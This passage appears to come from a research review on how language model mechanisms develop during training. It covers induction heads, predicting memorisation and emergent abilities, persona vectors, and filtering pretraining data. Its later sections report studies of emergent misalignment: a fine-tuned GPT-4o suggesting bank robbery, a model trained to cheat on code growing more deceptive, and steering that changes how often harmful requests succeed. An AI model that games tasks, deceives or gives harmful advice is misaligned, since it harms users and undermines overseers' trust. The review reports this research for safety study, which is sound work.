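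Yin and Steinhardt then looked at eight checkpoints for each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function vector heads had started with high induction scores, which fell as their function vector scores rose, but no function vector head became an induction head.

They offer two conjectures. Induction may be a simpler mechanism that helps a model learn function vectors before they replace it. Or the heads may combine induction with something else, so that their induction scores fall as their attention becomes more varied. The first conjecture does not explain why some function vector heads never had high induction scores, and the second does not easily explain why function vector heads with low induction scores matter so much. Eight checkpoints of ordinary training cannot show whether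 the early induction stage is necessary.

### Training without a reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by intervening in training. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on 41.7 billion tokens but excluded from the loss the 31.7% of positions where a model could predict the token by copying the continuation of an earlier pair. These tokens stayed in the text, but the model received no direct training signal for predicting them.

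| | Ordinary training | No loss on copyable tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy at repeating random tokens, step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Heads that ever scored above 80% on prefix matching | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Few-shot accuracy on 34 tasks that need a new answer | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same, with the answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

A third model, trained with the loss left out at the same number of random positions, repeated random tokens 93.5% of the time, so having less to learn from does not fully explain the drop in copying. The last two rows suggest that the ordinary model got some of its few-shot answers by copying labels from the examples.

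The model that could barely copy had no sudden transition in prefix matching, but it acquired the few-shot ability at about the same time as the ordinary model. Function vector heads still formed, and ablating them still reduced accuracy. This is strong evidence that the usual burst of induction heads does not have to come first. It does not rule out a smaller role for induction, since one strong prefix-matching head remained. Accuracy was low on many tasks, and the main comparison used one seed, though two further seeds and a larger model gave similar results.

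When Şahin and colleagues computed the original score only at positions where copying could not help, the ordinary model no longer improved suddenly. Most of the sudden change that Olsson and colleagues saw was therefore probably the model learning to copy.

### What the finished models left out

Many function vector heads began as induction heads, and the formation of induction heads coincided with the most visible change in the loss. A researcher who had only the finished large models could not have learned either fact from the final weights. They could have found that function vector heads matter most for few-shot tasks and that other induction heads hardly matter, and might naturally have concluded that induction was a separate and minor mechanism.

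A study of only the trained network would have missed some heads, including the strong early induction heads that later stopped doing induction. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* reports that in OLMoE, the scores of the two most selective of these heads fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1.

The two-layer labelling network would also have been puzzling because its final strategy depended heavily on the first layer, even though a one-layer network can learn the same strategy. Accuracy fell from 98.7% to 59.3% when researchers removed the first layer's contribution to what the second-layer heads copied. The training history suggests that this dependence began earlier, when the network was learning in context and the second layer had learned to work with the first.

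Studying training without careful ablations would have led to the opposite mistake, that of crediting induction heads with most in-context learning. That inference was reasonable, because the two appeared together in dozens of models. Ablations on larger finished models, with the overlap between the two kinds of head removed, showed that few-shot learning depends mainly on heads other than induction heads.

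Static analysis also had to come first, because researchers couldn't track induction heads until they knew what the heads do. A rising score during training also doesn't show how a head achieves it. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a different induction circuit. In this circuit, an earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends to the next position. Both circuits would pass the test on random tokens, so researchers have to examine the weights and the connections between heads to tell them apart.

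## Forecasting and intervening before training ends

Researchers usually find warning signs after a run ends, by studying the finished mechanism and searching earlier checkpoints for traces of it, as with progress measures in grokking. Barez and colleagues say that nearly all the evidence that internal changes precede changes in behaviour is retrospective. A sign found this way may fail on the next run because its timing may have been a coincidence. If each of 20 unrelated measurements has a 5% chance of jumping shortly before a given event, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them will.

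A forecast is a harder test, because the researcher has to fix the measurement and the prediction before learning the outcome. Many studies use an intermediate test called a backtest, in which the outcome already exists but the prediction uses only information from before it.

### Which text a model will memorise

Language models can reproduce some of their training text word for word, including personal information. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) asked whether a developer could predict, before training ends, which passages a large model will memorise. They counted a training sequence as memorised if a model, given its first 32 tokens, continued with exactly the next 32. They used smaller Pythia models and earlier checkpoints to predict what the finished 12-billion-parameter model had memorised.

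| Predictor | Share of the full run's compute | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finished 70-million-parameter model | 0.6% | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| Finished 1.4-billion-parameter model | 12% | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Finished 6.9-billion-parameter model | 58% | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Early checkpoint of the large model | 16% | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Middle checkpoint of the large model | 58% | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Late checkpoint of the large model | 86% | 0.94 | 0.92 |

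Precision is the share of the predictor's memorised sequences that the finished model also memorised. Recall is the share of the finished model's memorised sequences that the predictor had already memorised. Suppose the finished model memorises 1,000 sensitive sequences. The early checkpoint would flag about 545 sequences, including 500 of those 1,000, and miss the other 500. Biderman and colleagues care most about recall, because a false alarm wastes a trial that uses little compute, but a missed sequence means training a full model that leaks it. By that standard, the result is largely negative. An earlier draft reported much higher recall for checkpoints because of an error in the analysis.

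In their 2026 position paper, Biderman and colleagues cite this study as showing that checkpoints predict memorisation better than smaller finished models do. The table suggests that smaller finished models predict it better for the same compute, but the comparison is rough because the checkpoint figures cover only the first 23 million sequences. The position paper still lists this kind of forecast as an open problem for pretraining.

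Fine-tuning has proved easier to predict. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, fine-tuned a model once on a million passages, recorded which ones it memorised, and trained a classifier to predict this from measurements of the base model. They left out passages that the base model could already reproduce. One measurement is how much a single step of gradient descent on passage x lowers the loss on x:

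drop = L(θ; x) − L(θ − η∇L(θ; x); x)

The step is discarded after each test, so every passage is tested from the same weights θ. Other measurements include how well the base model predicts the passage and how well the text compresses.

For Pythia 1.4B, the classifier's ROC-AUC was between 0.90 and 0.999 on six kinds of text. ROC-AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random memorised passage above a random unmemorised one, so guessing gives 0.5. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on a different million passages. The top 1% of the classifier's ranking contained 95% of the memorised passages in general web text but only 7% of those in chatbot conversations. Because the model memorised about 4% of the conversations, even a perfect ranking could have put only a quarter of the memorised ones in the top 1%.

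Borkar and colleagues also used the predictions to reduce memorisation. When they removed the tenth of a code dataset with the highest predicted risk before fine-tuning Qwen-2.5 1.5B, the share of passages the model memorised fell from 3.72% to 1.87%. Removing a random tenth lowered it only to 3.65%. Across the datasets they tested, removing the riskiest tenth raised perplexity on new text of the same kind by at most 1.6%. This is strong evidence that a developer can predict and reduce memorisation before training starts. The method still needs one labelled fine-tuning run, though a classifier trained on one model or kind of text often worked on others.

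### Which abilities will appear

Some abilities stay near chance until a model's pretraining loss falls below a threshold. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to predict the threshold from models that had not reached it. They found that fine-tuning on a task lets weaker models, with a higher pretraining loss, start to improve at it, and that more examples move the threshold further. They fitted

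accuracy = A · max(E(D) − L, 0) + B
E(D) = k(log D)^α + C

where L is the pretraining loss, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, E(D) is the threshold and B is the accuracy below it. The other letters are constants that they estimated from the data. To predict what a model can do without fine-tuning, they extended the curve down to the handful of examples in a prompt.

The researchers fitted the curve to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 nats of the actual one. They also measured how early the method worked by leaving out later checkpoints. On MMLU, the first models to pass the threshold had used 4.3 times as much compute as the models used to make the prediction. The ratio was 3.9 on school mathematics, 2.3 on grammar and 1.9 on common-sense questions.

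These are backtests, because Snell and colleagues chose benchmarks on which larger models had already improved, and compared versions of their formula on the same four benchmarks. They also made one real forecast, for a difficult programming benchmark on which LLaMA 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters could solve almost none of the problems. They used the formula to estimate the threshold at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this because it would take a larger model trained on the same data.

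The method does not look inside the model. Snell and colleagues do not know whether fine-tuning speeds up an internal change or brings out an ability the model already has. Interpretability might answer that question, but the forecasts do not depend on the answer.

### Persona vectors

Internal measurements play a direct part in work on persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations associated with traits such as malice or sycophancy. To find one, researchers prompt a model to show the trait and then to show its opposite, and subtract the average activations:

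v = average activation with the trait − average activation with its opposite

Adding v to the activations while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Researchers call this steering.

According to Barez and colleagues, researchers in the original 2025 study found that movement along these vectors during fine-tuning correlated strongly with changes in the model's traits. They could also flag training examples likely to induce a trait before fine-tuning began. To limit such changes, they used preventative steering, adding the vector during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards. If fitting the training data requires activations to move two units along v, and the researcher adds those two units, gradient descent tends to build less of the shift into the weights.

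Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested the method independently on three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Fine-tuning without steering produced trait scores of 89% to 100%. With the strongest steering, the scores were:

| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 77% |
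| Qwen2.5-14B | 76% | 70% |

Steering also changed how the models handled harmful requests. Steering against hallucination cut the success rate of such requests on Qwen2.5-7B from 72% to 4%. But fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have weakened the model's refusals, so steering may mainly have undone that damage. Steering against sycophancy raised the success rate on the Llama model from 8% to 12%. General knowledge scores changed little, so a developer who checked only those and the target trait would have missed both effects. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

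*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) looked for four persona vectors at 17 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. The first usable vectors appeared within 0.22% of pretraining, about as soon as the model could write coherently enough for the method to work, but the humour vector had barely emerged by the end. Vectors from early checkpoints could steer the finished assistant, even though the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions.

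A developer could therefore begin monitoring some traits almost at once. But a usable "evil" vector is weak evidence that the finished model will behave badly, because its existence means only that the model can represent the trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that later training on human preferences did the most to weaken the effect of the evil and sycophancy vectors.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

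Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad answers can make it behave badly in unrelated situations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In one example, after fine-tuning on incorrect car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the internal cause of this misalignment. They applied the same sparse autoencoder to GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the autoencoder's 2.1 million features by how much their activity rose on a set of test prompts. They then steered the original model with the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding this feature to the original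 model caused misalignment, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed the misalignment.

When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures of good and bad examples, the feature became clearly more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose above zero when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the computer code was bad.

The comparison is between separate models trained on different mixtures, so it does not show that the feature gives advance warning within a training run. Nobody showed that the models with 5% bad data would have become misaligned with more training on the same mixture. The feature may have detected mild misalignment that the test missed, or a harmless change. One other result supports the first explanation. A model trained to cheat on programming tasks also scored zero on the main test, but it had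 become more deceptive, and the toxic persona feature was more active in it.

The researchers found the feature by studying models they already knew were misaligned. To see whether they could have found it without that knowledge, they repeated the ranking on the fine-tuning data instead of the test prompts, and the feature was still in the top 100. They don't know how they would have identified it as a cause without a known behaviour to test for. They also point out that their fine-tuning was brief and narrow, which made the change easier to find.

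In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) made similar comparisons in four open-weight models. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models. They searched a million web documents for the likely sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This makes it plausible that the features came from such stories, but confirming it would require training a model without those stories.

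Model diffing, which compares a model before and after fine-tuning, is a compromise between static and developmental analysis. It needs only two checkpoints, and outsiders can do it whenever a developer releases both the base and fine-tuned models. It narrows the search to what fine-tuning changed, but does not show the order of the changes or problems that both models share. After long fine-tuning, a single autoencoder may no longer suit both models, and a crosscoder can misclassify shared features as new.

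### Keeping knowledge out of the model

Developers can also change the pretraining data so that a dangerous ability does not form. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without biology documents that could help someone make a weapon. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. A milder version used a classifier to restore some of the final-phase documents that contained such terms. Filtering used less than 1% of the training compute.

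The filtered models did much worse on a test of this knowledge and no worse on unrelated abilities. When O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, the models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. In earlier work, several hundred steps or fewer undid such safeguards.

Because the team trained comparison models on unfiltered data, the result is strong evidence that filtering caused the difference. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information in its prompt, and no defence the team tested withstood an attack that combined such prompts with fine-tuning. Filtering also requires developers to know in advance what to keep out. It doesn't involve monitoring the model's internals, so the result supports changing training more than interpreting it.

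### Final weights and the cost of a history

A developer or outside auditor can do a static analysis with only the final weights, and its results apply to the model that people will use. A warning from halfway through pretraining may be out of date by release, because later training stages can remove a trait or introduce a new one.

A static search can still miss usable directions. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) uses persona vectors to audit finished open-weight models. For some traits, the standard method found no usable direction, but transferring a vector from a related fine-tuned model revealed one. The paper leaves open whether an audit would remain valid after further fine-tuning. An audit of the final weights also comes too late to avoid the cost of a bad training run.

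Developmental analysis requires more storage than static analysis because it uses many checkpoints of the same model. At two bytes per weight, a checkpoint of a 12-billion-parameter model takes up 24 gigabytes, and 154 of them take up about 3.7 terabytes. For a trillion-parameter model, 154 checkpoints would take up about 308 terabytes, not counting the optimiser's stored values.

Analysing the checkpoints can take even more resources than storing them. Biderman and colleagues estimate in their memorisation study that running a model over all its training data takes about a third of the compute used to train it. Doing this at seven checkpoints would take more than twice the training compute, so they tested only the first 64 tokens of each 2,048-token sequence. Researchers also have to write much of the software themselves. According to *LensLapse*, the public tools for checkpoint suites mostly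 show loss curves and fixed galleries of outputs.

Outsiders usually don't have the checkpoints or training data of leading models, and auditors of closed models may not have the final weights either. Even developers rarely repeat a large training run, and the ten-seed Pythia runs go up to only 410 million parameters, so researchers know little about how much chance affects the development of much larger models.

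### Correcting a run in progress

Barez and colleagues describe what a complete system would do:

1. Monitor a chosen ability or internal measurement at successive checkpoints.
2. Set an acceptable range in advance and decide how to respond if the measurement leaves it.
3. If it does, change the data or training method, or return to an earlier checkpoint and resume from there.
4. Test whether the change worked and whether the problem comes back with more training.

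In November 2026 they reported that no published system did all of this at scale. Persona vectors come closest, since researchers have demonstrated each step for fine-tuning. Two other studies from that month improve parts of the process but do not cover all of it. Borkar and colleagues predict memorisation and remove risky data before fine-tuning, but do not monitor a run in progress. Tang and colleagues improve the last step by testing for side effects.

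In pretraining, the second step may be the hardest. Returning to an earlier checkpoint could waste weeks of work, so a developer needs to know how often a warning sign appears in runs that would have ended well. Estimating that rate takes many runs, but developers usually do only one run at the largest scale.
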